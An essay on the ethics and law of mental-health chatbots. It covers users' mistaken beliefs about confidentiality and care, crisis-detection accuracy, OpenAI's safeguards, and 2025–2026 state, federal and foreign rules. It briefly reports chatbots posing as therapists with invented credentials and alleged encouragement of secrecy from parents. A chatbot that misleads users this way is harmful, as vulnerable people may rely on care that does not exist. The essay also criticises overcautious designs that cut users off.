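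The same approach can apply to chatbots. Imagine a man who lives alone, is waiting for therapy and wrongly believes that his chatbot will alert someone if he is in danger. On most evenings, this does him no harm. Becoming suicidal one night would be the trigger, because his belief could then stop him from ringing anyone. He would be safer with Jane's chatbot, which does alert a therapist, so his vulnerability depends partly on the product. A company could protect him by changing what the chatbot does or correcting his belief, without identifying him as vulnerable.

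Groups are still useful because committees need rules they can apply, and Palk and colleagues accept that some reference to groups is inevitable. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* points out that treating everyone as vulnerable makes the particular needs of people at high risk harder to see.

### Does desperation undermine consent?

If desperate people can't consent properly, there is a case for restricting what anyone may offer them. Ethicists have debated this in connection with deep brain stimulation for severe, long-lasting anorexia. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2017) reports that anorexia has the highest death rate of any psychiatric disorder and that few treatments help in such cases. A few small studies without control groups suggest that up to half of patients benefit from stimulation. But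 surgery can cause seizures, strokes and occasionally death, and years of malnutrition make it riskier. Some patients have gained weight to join a trial, though this had previously seemed impossible for them.

Park and colleagues worry that desperate patients may hold the therapeutic misconception. They also worry about patients who understand a trial well but accept a high risk for a small chance of recovery because nothing else is available. They think this leaves such patients open to exploitation.

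Some ethicists think a lack of options can make consent involuntary even when a person fully understands what they are agreeing to. Their example in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* is someone who can't bear buying heroin on the street but can't give it up either. If every alternative is unacceptable, this person might join a trial for that reason alone, because it supplies the drug. The ethicists acknowledge that their argument is hypothetical, since they have no evidence of how people with heroin addiction make this decision.

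Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, are concerned that a perceived threat could invalidate a patient's consent, even if the threat isn't real. A highwayman coerces his victim by making the consequences of refusal very bad. Similarly, a patient might agree to brain surgery because she thinks doctors will otherwise force-feed her. Maslen and colleagues suggest that an independent panel could reassure her, or that doctors could promise never to force-feed her. But that promise would apply even when force-feeding was the only way to save her life, which seems a very great risk to take to make her consent more valid.

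Allmark and Mason (2005) argue in *Should desperate volunteers be included in randomised controlled trials?* that desperate volunteers are not coerced. These are people who join a trial because it is the only way to get a new treatment, and who are disappointed if they are assigned to the control group. They argue that nobody has a right to an unproven treatment, so doctors who offer it only within a trial are not withholding anything they owe. Their argument covers only trials in which experts are uncertain which option is better. They add that excluding desperate people would make it hard to test treatments for newborn babies or the dying.

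The main question is whether valid consent requires an acceptable alternative, or only that nobody has wrongfully taken the alternatives away. Requiring an acceptable alternative seems too strict, because someone with a burst appendix has none but can still consent to surgery. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* also holds that people can choose voluntarily in circumstances they would never have wanted.

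This doesn't solve the problem of misunderstanding. Allmark and Mason accept that hope can keep people from seeing the facts, and one parent told them that "all you listen to is that your child is damaged".

A woman who can't afford therapy may talk to ChatGPT every night while knowing that it isn't therapy. There is no mistake to correct, and blocking her would take away one of her few options. If she wrongly thinks the law protects her messages as it protects a therapist's notes, she needs to be told that it doesn't. In either case, her desperation alone doesn't justify a restriction, but a company would be wrong to exploit it, for example by charging her more when she sounds upset.

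### When protection becomes exclusion

Special protection can easily turn into exclusion. *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* observes that once a stigmatised group is labelled vulnerable, committees often protect its members by keeping them out of research. This can create new layers of vulnerability. Palk and colleagues note that if studies leave out the most severe cases, better treatments for those cases may take longer to arrive.

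Silverman (2011), in *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials*, describes two opposite errors. Researchers may ask a relative to decide for a patient who could have decided for themselves, or they may accept consent from a patient who was not capable of giving it. Stricter rules usually make the second error less common but the first more common.

*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* reports a small trial that took a more individual approach. The researchers chose patients who were well able to make decisions, and an independent psychiatrist and ethicist assessed each one and acted as their advocate. Three of the seven patients responded, none had serious adverse events, and all chose to continue after the first year. Seven patients are too few to show how well the treatment works, but a ban on desperate volunteers would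 have excluded all of them, including the three who responded. Those three and their families called the treatment life-changing.

The chatbot equivalent of exclusion would be ending the conversation whenever someone mentioned self-harm. This could be particularly hard on people who use a chatbot because they are ashamed to talk to a person or are waiting months for a therapist. It would usually be better for the chatbot to keep talking and add something such as a helpline number or an offer to contact a friend. But companies cannot have psychiatrists assess hundreds of millions of users, so they have to rely on software to work out who needs this.

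### How accurate can a crisis detector be?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of crisis in a given week. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fell into more than one category. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, of whom 0.15% would be about 1.35 million people.

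Because crises are rare, even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose that 1% of a million users are in acute distress, and that a detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | In acute distress | Not in acute distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
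| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

If 1% of users were in acute distress, only about 15% of the detector's flags would be correct. If 0.15% were, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 49,900 wrongly, so fewer than 3% would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

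The harm done by false alarms depends on how the company responds to a flag. Showing a helpline number to 49,500 people who don't need it does little harm, but telling their mothers that their children may be suicidal would do a lot. Human reviewers can reduce false alarms. If they confirmed 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, they would send 10,575 alerts, of which 77% would be correct. But they would have to read the private conversations of 58,500 people, most of whom were never in acute distress.

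### What OpenAI does now

In September 2025, OpenAI said it had begun routing some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it considered more consistent in applying safety guidelines (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). Users didn't have to do anything, and a false alarm meant only that a different model replied.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a newer feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative, who must accept the invitation. If software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they are concerned, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they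 check in with the user. The message does not include any of the conversation.

Unlike the man described in the California complaint, a ChatGPT user who has set up a trusted contact would be right to think that a person may review suicidal messages and tell someone. A user who has only heard about the feature may wrongly assume that it covers them too. Explanations of what a chatbot can't do therefore have to match both the product and the user's settings.

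OpenAI has also tried to detect danger that shows only over several conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In tests designed to imitate high-risk situations, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 39% across separate conversations.

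Such notes could help with a weakness that *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) found in three small open-source mental-health chatbots. When simulated users asked directly about suicide, the chatbots gave suitable crisis information 85% to 92% of the time. But all three sometimes missed suicidal thoughts that emerged indirectly over several messages, for example when a user wondered whether anyone would notice if they were gone. The researchers used software to search for conversations that went wrong, so their results don't show how often this happens. Larger commercial chatbots may also do better.

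One proposal is to lower the threshold for detecting a crisis when a user's history suggests a higher risk. This would catch more indirect remarks but also produce more false alarms about people who have been ill before and are now well.

All of these methods reduce privacy to some extent. Software has to examine everyone's messages to find the few that raise concern, and safety summaries are sensitive records even if the company soon deletes them. Detection could also discourage people from confiding in chatbots. The Brazilian man who turned to chatbots after his therapist revealed his secrets might stop mentioning suicidal thoughts if he knew that staff could read his messages. Trusted Contact partly avoids this problem because users choose whether to enrol, but people with nobody to nominate may need it most.

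### Loneliness is harder to detect

A person in crisis often says something that software can recognise, but a lonely person may not. A lonely widower who asks for help with a crossword every evening may look to the software just like someone who enjoys crosswords. OpenAI's 2026 work on context covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not loneliness.

The closest thing to loneliness that OpenAI measures is emotional reliance, such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships with people. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with others when a user says they prefer talking to AI. But attachment may be a poor indicator of loneliness, since the users who felt closest to their chatbot in Sahandi and Banks's survey were the least lonely. A detector that looked for attachment could therefore miss many lonely users and flag users who aren't lonely.

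A company could ask users to fill in a loneliness questionnaire, but many would find this intrusive, and it is unclear what the company should do with the answers, since there is no emergency service for loneliness. If the aim is to correct the care belief, looking for signs of that belief would be more useful. When a user writes, "You have to keep this secret, you're my therapist", the chatbot could explain who can see the conversation. This would help anyone who made the mistake, whether or not they were lonely, and the company wouldn't have to guess at their state of mind.

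### Most mistaken users may not be distressed

Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users are distressed, and that 60% of them mistake it for therapy, compared with 40% of other users. Distressed users are then considerably more likely to make the mistake, but most of the people who make it are not distressed. Among 100,000 users, 6,000 distressed users and 36,000 others would be mistaken. Even if a company corrected every distressed user's mistake, about 86% of the mistaken users would remain so.

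If every distressed user held the care belief, they would still be only 22% of believers. That share depends much more on how many users are distressed. If half of an app's users were distressed, they would make up 60% of believers at the original rates of 60% and 40%. But such an app wouldn't need a detector to reach them, because it could explain its limits to everyone who signed up.

In a study of clinical trials that Silverman cites, participants with more acute and severe disease were more likely to hold the therapeutic misconception. But 70% of the more than 270 participants held it, so explaining the trials only to the sickest would probably have left many others mistaken.

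Distressed users may suffer most of the harm even if most believers are not distressed. Suppose that over a year, the care belief leads to serious harm for one in 100 distressed believers, perhaps because they wait for help that never comes, and for one in 3,000 of the others. This would harm 60 distressed people and 12 others, so distressed users would be only 14% of believers but suffer 83% of the harm. A crisis service aimed at them could prevent most of the harm without correcting most of the mistaken beliefs.

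People also move between these groups. Someone who is calm when they sign up may become suicidal a year later and still believe that the chatbot will send help. This is a good reason to give everyone the facts early, although we don't yet know whether distressed people would remember or use them.

### Laws that cover every user

In 2025, Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed laws on AI therapy or mental-health chatbots. The laws' main rules apply regardless of a user's age or state of mind.

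- **Illinois** banned companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation.
- **Nevada** banned AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental-health care, and from programming a chatbot to present itself as a therapist. The maximum fine is $15,000 per violation.
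- **Utah** allowed mental-health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are not human. It also restricted advertising within them and, with some exceptions, banned companies from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information and messages.

Nevada's approach most directly addresses users' beliefs about a chatbot's competence. A character with invented credentials, like the one on Meta's AI Studio, can mislead users whether or not they are distressed, and banning claims to such credentials takes nothing useful away from anyone.

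Utah's disclosure rule probably changes few beliefs, since nearly everyone already knows that a chatbot isn't human. The state's privacy rules may do more, because they bring companies' practices closer to what users already assume. If a user thinks that her chatbot's maker can't sell what she tells it, a law against selling it can make that belief true even if she never reads a disclosure.

Illinois's ban is the most open to the charge of paternalism, because it removes an option from people who may have few others. Allmark and Mason's argument that nobody has a right to unproven treatment could be used to defend it. But that defence weakens as trials such as Therabot's provide evidence that some chatbots work. The ban applies however well a chatbot works, because it depends on who conducts the therapy.

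These three laws may also not cover general-purpose chatbots that never claim to offer therapy, even though many people use them for therapy. None of the laws requires such chatbots to tell users who can read their messages or whether anyone will respond in an emergency. Requiring this would address the most dangerous mistakes users could make about the care they are getting, and companies could comply without identifying distressed or lonely users.

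## Do rules set by age fit the evidence?

Rules set by age fit only part of the evidence. A cutoff at 18 is easy to apply, and young teenagers feel closer to chatbots that talk like friends. But adults respond to that style too, and nobody has shown that a 17-year-old is more likely than a 25-year-old to mistake a chatbot for a therapist. Rules that address this mistake most directly, such as bans on chatbots posing as professionals, make sense for users of any age.

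### The rules in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal messages that includes referring users to a crisis line. Companies must also say that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled. These duties apply whatever the user's age. If a company knows that a user is under 18, it must also tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material.

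In September 2026, California passed a much stricter law named after Adam Raine. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child's chatbot must not remember earlier conversations, and the child can use it for only one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

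Most of the new duties begin in July 2027, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) appears to repeal the older duties towards minors in January 2027. If so, Californian children will lose the required break reminders six months before they get the time limits.

New York's governor signed another law in late October 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). It bans twelve features for users under 18 and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked. For these users, a chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with them, flatter them, or ask about their feelings unprompted. The law covers most chatbots that can hold an open-ended conversation, including general-purpose ones.

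The GUARD Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would ban under-18s from using AI companions. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, and the law firm Covington described it as awaiting consideration by the full Senate. The House passed its own package of child-safety measures in June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with the Senate make the future of federal rules unclear.

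| Measure | Whom it covers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force | Everyone, with extra duties towards known minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Under-18s | Up to $5,000 per child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones; injured children can sue |
| New York's law, from January 2027 | Under-18s and users of unknown age | The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation |
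| GUARD Act, proposed | Under-18s for the ban on companions, everyone for the disclosures | Up to $250,000 per violation |

Other governments have set or proposed rules based on age. Since March 2026, Australia's online-safety codes have required AI companion services to check users' ages before giving them access to sexual content or content that encourages self-harm. Fines can reach A$49.5 million. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would require a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship. The draft also included special protections for elderly users.

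In September 2025, the American Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit harm to children from chatbots that act as companions. It has so far made no rules for these chatbots.

Companies have set their own rules for users under 18. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for them in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, switch off memory and receive a warning if the company sees signs of acute distress. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. It gives the teenage version to anyone who seems to be under 18, but adults it misjudges can prove their age. Companies can change these policies without outside approval, so the policies are easier to undo than a law.

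### Rules about posing as a professional

Several of these rules address the care belief, but mostly just the part that credits a chatbot with a therapist's competence. The GUARD Act would forbid any chatbot to claim, directly or indirectly, that it is a licensed professional such as a therapist. It would also require every chatbot to tell users, at the start of each conversation and regularly afterward, that it does not provide psychological services. These provisions cover adults as well, although supporters present the bill as protection for children.

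That seems right. An invented licence number is false whatever the user's age, and there is no evidence that people stop believing such claims when they turn 18. Still, users may stop reading a notice that repeats all day. The notice also doesn't cover who can see their messages.

New York's ban covers some claims that the GUARD Act's rule on licences might not. A chatbot that writes "as your therapist, I'm worried about you" implies a professional relationship, though it may not be claiming a licence. The ban could therefore make under-18s and users of unknown age less likely to believe that a chatbot has a therapist's duties. A chatbot could still write the same sentence to an adult who has proved their age, unless another law forbids it.

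Adam's Law regulates what a chatbot does as well as what it claims. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it was designed for this and federal rules on medical devices and health privacy both apply to it. This exception leaves room for a product supported by good evidence. But treatment may be hard to distinguish from ordinary support. If a 15-year-old says she can't sleep before exams, a chatbot that suggests a breathing exercise from CBT might be treating her anxiety or just giving advice she could find in a magazine.

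Confidentiality gets less attention, but if a child's account is linked to a parent's, Adam's Law requires the company to tell the child in clear language that the parent may be notified about signs of danger. This corrects a belief about confidentiality that could matter a great deal to a teenager. The law also bans selling children's personal information from chatbots. Like Utah's privacy rules, the ban brings companies' practices closer to what users may already assume, but it is much weaker than a therapist's duty of confidentiality.

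Another provision of the law could produce useful evidence. By 2028, and every two years after that, companies must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. The law does not require companies to ask children whether they think a chatbot keeps secrets or can send help, but companies could add those questions to the required tests at little extra cost.

### Romance, flattery and time limits

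Many of the rules for minors are about attachment. New York's law bans chatbots from claiming human emotions or a personal relationship. Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent romantic talk, excessive praise, claims to a special understanding of the child, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

The evidence supports restricting this style if the aim is to reduce attachment, but it doesn't justify restricting it only for people under 18. The young teenagers in Kim's experiment felt closer to the warmer chatbot, which promised to have the student's back no matter what. That promise would probably break New York's law. The British adults in Kirk's study also saw friendlier chatbots more as friends.

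A ban on warmth could also go too far. New York's law restricts unprompted questions about a user's emotions, so a chatbot might have to answer a boy's question about being bullied without asking how he feels. Adults in Kirk's study sometimes felt worse after parting from the coldest version. A chatbot can probably be kind without claiming to have feelings, but a company facing a penalty of $25,000 per violation may decide it is safer to make its chatbot cold.

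The case for time limits is weaker. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer in the MIT and OpenAI experiment ended up lonelier, but the extra time may not have caused this. Nobody has shown that two hours a day is a meaningful threshold. A limit may still be worth having to protect the sleep of a 12-year-old who would otherwise talk to a chatbot until three in the morning.

These measures would do little to stop teenagers from mistaking chatbots for therapy, even if they ended attachment to chatbots. A teenager who uses a chatbot for 20 minutes a day and finds it dull may still assume that nobody else can read what he writes. Requiring the chatbot to say that it isn't human won't correct that assumption, because he almost certainly knows that already.

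### What happens in a crisis

California's 2025 law requires crisis referrals for users of every age, which makes sense because suicidal thoughts are not confined to teenagers.

When a company decides that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, Adam's Law requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child an easy way to connect to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that companies will have to alert parents, but the law lets them offer the crisis line instead. A teenager who heard only that chatbots must now alert parents might expect a parent to be told when the company has only offered a crisis line.

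The choice also means the same belief could be true on one app and false on another. Suppose two 15-year-old girls both think their chatbot would tell someone if they were in danger. The first has linked her account to her mother's, and the company notifies parents. The second uses an app that only shows her a button for the 988 crisis line. The second girl's care belief is false and could lead to her death, and a general lesson on AI at school wouldn't tell her which kind of app she has.

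New York's new law may make it harder for chatbots to act on earlier signs of risk. It forbids them from using information about a minor's mental health that the minor gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The aim is presumably to stop companies from using children's private troubles to keep them talking. But OpenAI's safety summaries depend on remembering those earlier signs. If a boy talks about suicide on Monday and asks for help with a goodbye letter on Wednesday, the law appears to stop the chatbot from connecting the two. California avoids this problem by allowing companies to keep information they need for a child's safety. New York's attorney general can write regulations under the law, which might clarify the point.

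### The lawsuits and Character.AI's bankruptcy

State officials are also using older laws that don't depend on age. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of breaking consumer-protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT pushes teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Gioino, 2026, *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action*). Iowa alleges that it gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

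These are allegations, and they mostly concern what ChatGPT wrote or how OpenAI described it, not what users believed. But consumer-protection law applies when a company misleads people, which is closer to the care belief than what most of the new rules address. It could also help distressed adults, whom a law for minors would not cover.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy the same month, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. TechSpot reported in November 2026 that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In December, Character.AI said that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that users' data would transfer with it, except the accounts and data of under-18s.

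Under the exception, a 17-year-old's messages will stay out of the sale, while those of an 18-year-old who confided the same things will go to a new owner. A therapist who closes a practice still owes former clients confidentiality. Any adult who assumed that Character.AI owed them the same was mistaken, and the mistake has worse consequences for them than for a minor.

### Does anything change at 18?

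Most American states let people sign contracts and consent to their own medical treatment at 18. That is a sensible age to end a parent's control over a child's account, but it is less useful for predicting what someone believes about chatbots.

Research on adolescent development shows that reasoning matures by around 16 and impulse control keeps improving into the twenties, with no sudden change at 18. A cutoff of 18 is therefore probably too high for a rule meant to help people who can't understand a privacy notice, and may be too low for one meant to help people who confide on impulse.

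A single age limit also treats all minors alike. A 12-year-old may need a simple explanation of what a company is and why it keeps messages, while a 17-year-old who lives away from home and has been in therapy may understand this better than her parents do. Under New York's law, the same twelve bans cover both until they turn 18 and the company has checked their age. A chatbot could then claim a relationship with the older one, even if she was depressed.

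Distressed adults are the largest group that rules for under-18s leave out. Such a rule would not have helped the man who allegedly expected a human to review his messages to ChatGPT. These rules also exclude many of the young people who ask chatbots for mental-health advice, since asking becomes more common with age.

Older people in trials tended to be more likely to hold the therapeutic misconception, so lawmakers who based age rules on this evidence might well start with them. The pattern may not hold for chatbots, but China's draft was at least consistent with it, since it protected elderly users as well as children.

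### What parents don't know

Rules that rely on parents assume parents know their child is using a chatbot, but most young Americans who ask chatbots for mental-health advice tell no one.

Adam's Law tries to deal with this by requiring companies to actively promote parental controls. If no parent links an account, the strict settings stay in place, so a child with an uninvolved parent still has time limits. That is an advantage over voluntary controls. But the company can't notify a parent it has no contact with, so an alert is least likely to work for a child who has told nobody.

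In Kim's experiment, the children most drawn to a caring chatbot reported worse family relationships, so they may also find their parents hard to talk to. If a company alerted their parents, some could get help they were afraid to ask for, but others could be punished. Under Adam's Law, a company shouldn't notify a parent if this risks serious harm to the child, but it is unclear how a company would know, since a boy whose father hits him may never have mentioned it.

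Parents can also misunderstand, as many did in the British depression trial. If a mother consents to her son using a chatbot because she, like him, wrongly believes that a clinician monitors it, her consent doesn't correct the mistake for either of them.

### How research law treats children

Medical research has faced a similar question for decades. American regulations on research with children, known as Subpart D, allow under-18s to take part but, except in special cases, require a parent's permission and the child's assent if the child is capable of giving it. Assent means actively agreeing, not just staying quiet. The board that reviews a study considers the children's age, maturity and psychological state when it decides whether they can assent.

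The rules also get stricter as the risk rises. If a study involves no more than minimal risk, one parent's permission is usually enough. A riskier study is acceptable if it might directly benefit the child and that possible benefit justifies the risk. If it offers no such benefit, the risk can be only slightly more than minimal, the study must be likely to produce vital knowledge about the child's condition, and both parents must normally agree. Any other study needs special approval from the federal government.

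Something like this could work for chatbots. A homework helper that can't discuss anything else might need only a clear notice. A general-purpose chatbot that talks about feelings and remembers them might need parental involvement for younger teenagers, and a romantic companion might be off limits to all minors. A mental-health chatbot with good trial evidence could take on more difficult conversations, because it offers a prospect of benefit. Adam's Law already has a small version of that last tier, an exception for regulated medical devices.

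Assent would serve a different purpose with chatbots, though. In research, it stops adults from enrolling children who don't want to take part. Children usually sign up for chatbots on their own, so their willingness is rarely in doubt. The useful part of assent is the explanation that comes before it, but even that can fail, as it did with the German children with ADHD. A company that took assent seriously would check what a child had understood instead of just recording that they had pressed "agree".

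Research law also lets a review board waive parental permission if requiring it wouldn't protect the child, for instance in a study of neglected or abused children. The board must put another safeguard in place. Chatbot laws could similarly let a 16-year-old nominate an aunt or a school counsellor to receive alerts instead of a parent.

The main difficulty is that a chatbot company can't judge the maturity of every 14-year-old who signs up. A review board looks at one study, and the researchers then meet each child, but a chatbot company may have millions of young users it never meets. It can sort products into tiers fairly easily.

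### Bright lines or graded rules?

This difficulty is much of the case for a fixed age cutoff. Under a fixed cutoff, a company can't argue that a particular 15-year-old was mature for her age. Without one, the company would also be the one judging users' maturity or distress, and it has an interest in keeping young users. A cutoff at 18 can also be justified without showing that minors mistake chatbots for therapy more often than adults do. Minors have less power to leave a bad situation, and most people think society owes them more protection, even from mistakes that adults make just as often.

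With a single cutoff at adulthood, a company also needs to know only whether someone is an adult, while a rule with steps at 13 and 16 requires a closer estimate of age. If software that estimates age from faces is wrong by two years, it will put many 15-year-olds in the wrong group, but it will rarely classify a 12-year-old as an adult.

Age checks still burden adults. According to Eichen and Leong, California's proposed regulations reject a user's own word as proof and allow methods such as facial analysis and government identification. New York accepts a user's word only if they say they are a minor, but it requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't use a government document or that keeps the user anonymous. A man who talks to a chatbot because he is too ashamed to see a therapist may not want to scan his face or show his passport to use it. In *How Policymakers Should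 (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans are ineffective ideas copied from social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

Supporters of graded rules can also argue that a ban would cut minors off from tools that might help them. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of New York's bill would in effect shut minors out of educational and general-purpose tools. The group represents businesses that would have to comply. The final law doesn't ban minors from chatbots, but companies could exclude them anyway, since that may be cheaper than redesigning a product for them. A 17-year-old on a waiting list for therapy would then either lose something that might help or lie about her age and get the adult version with no protections.

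In California, the objection that age checks are intrusive is also weaker than it looks, because the age signal that phones and app stores must pass to apps already separates users into under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. Adam's Law makes some use of these groups. It requires a control that lets parents block all access for children under 16, and its rules on memory change at 16. It could use the groups more with little further loss of privacy, at least for people who use an app.

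The evidence favours the strictest limits on attachment and time for under-16s, and looser limits for 16- and 17-year-olds. This judgement is based on how adolescents reason in general, because no study has compared the two groups' beliefs about chatbots. A ban on romantic chatbots doesn't depend on that comparison and could still cover everyone under 18.

There is much less reason to use age to decide who is told the facts that matter most in a crisis. A 13-year-old and a 50-year-old both need to know whether anyone is reading their messages and whether anyone will come to help, though the 13-year-old may need simpler words.
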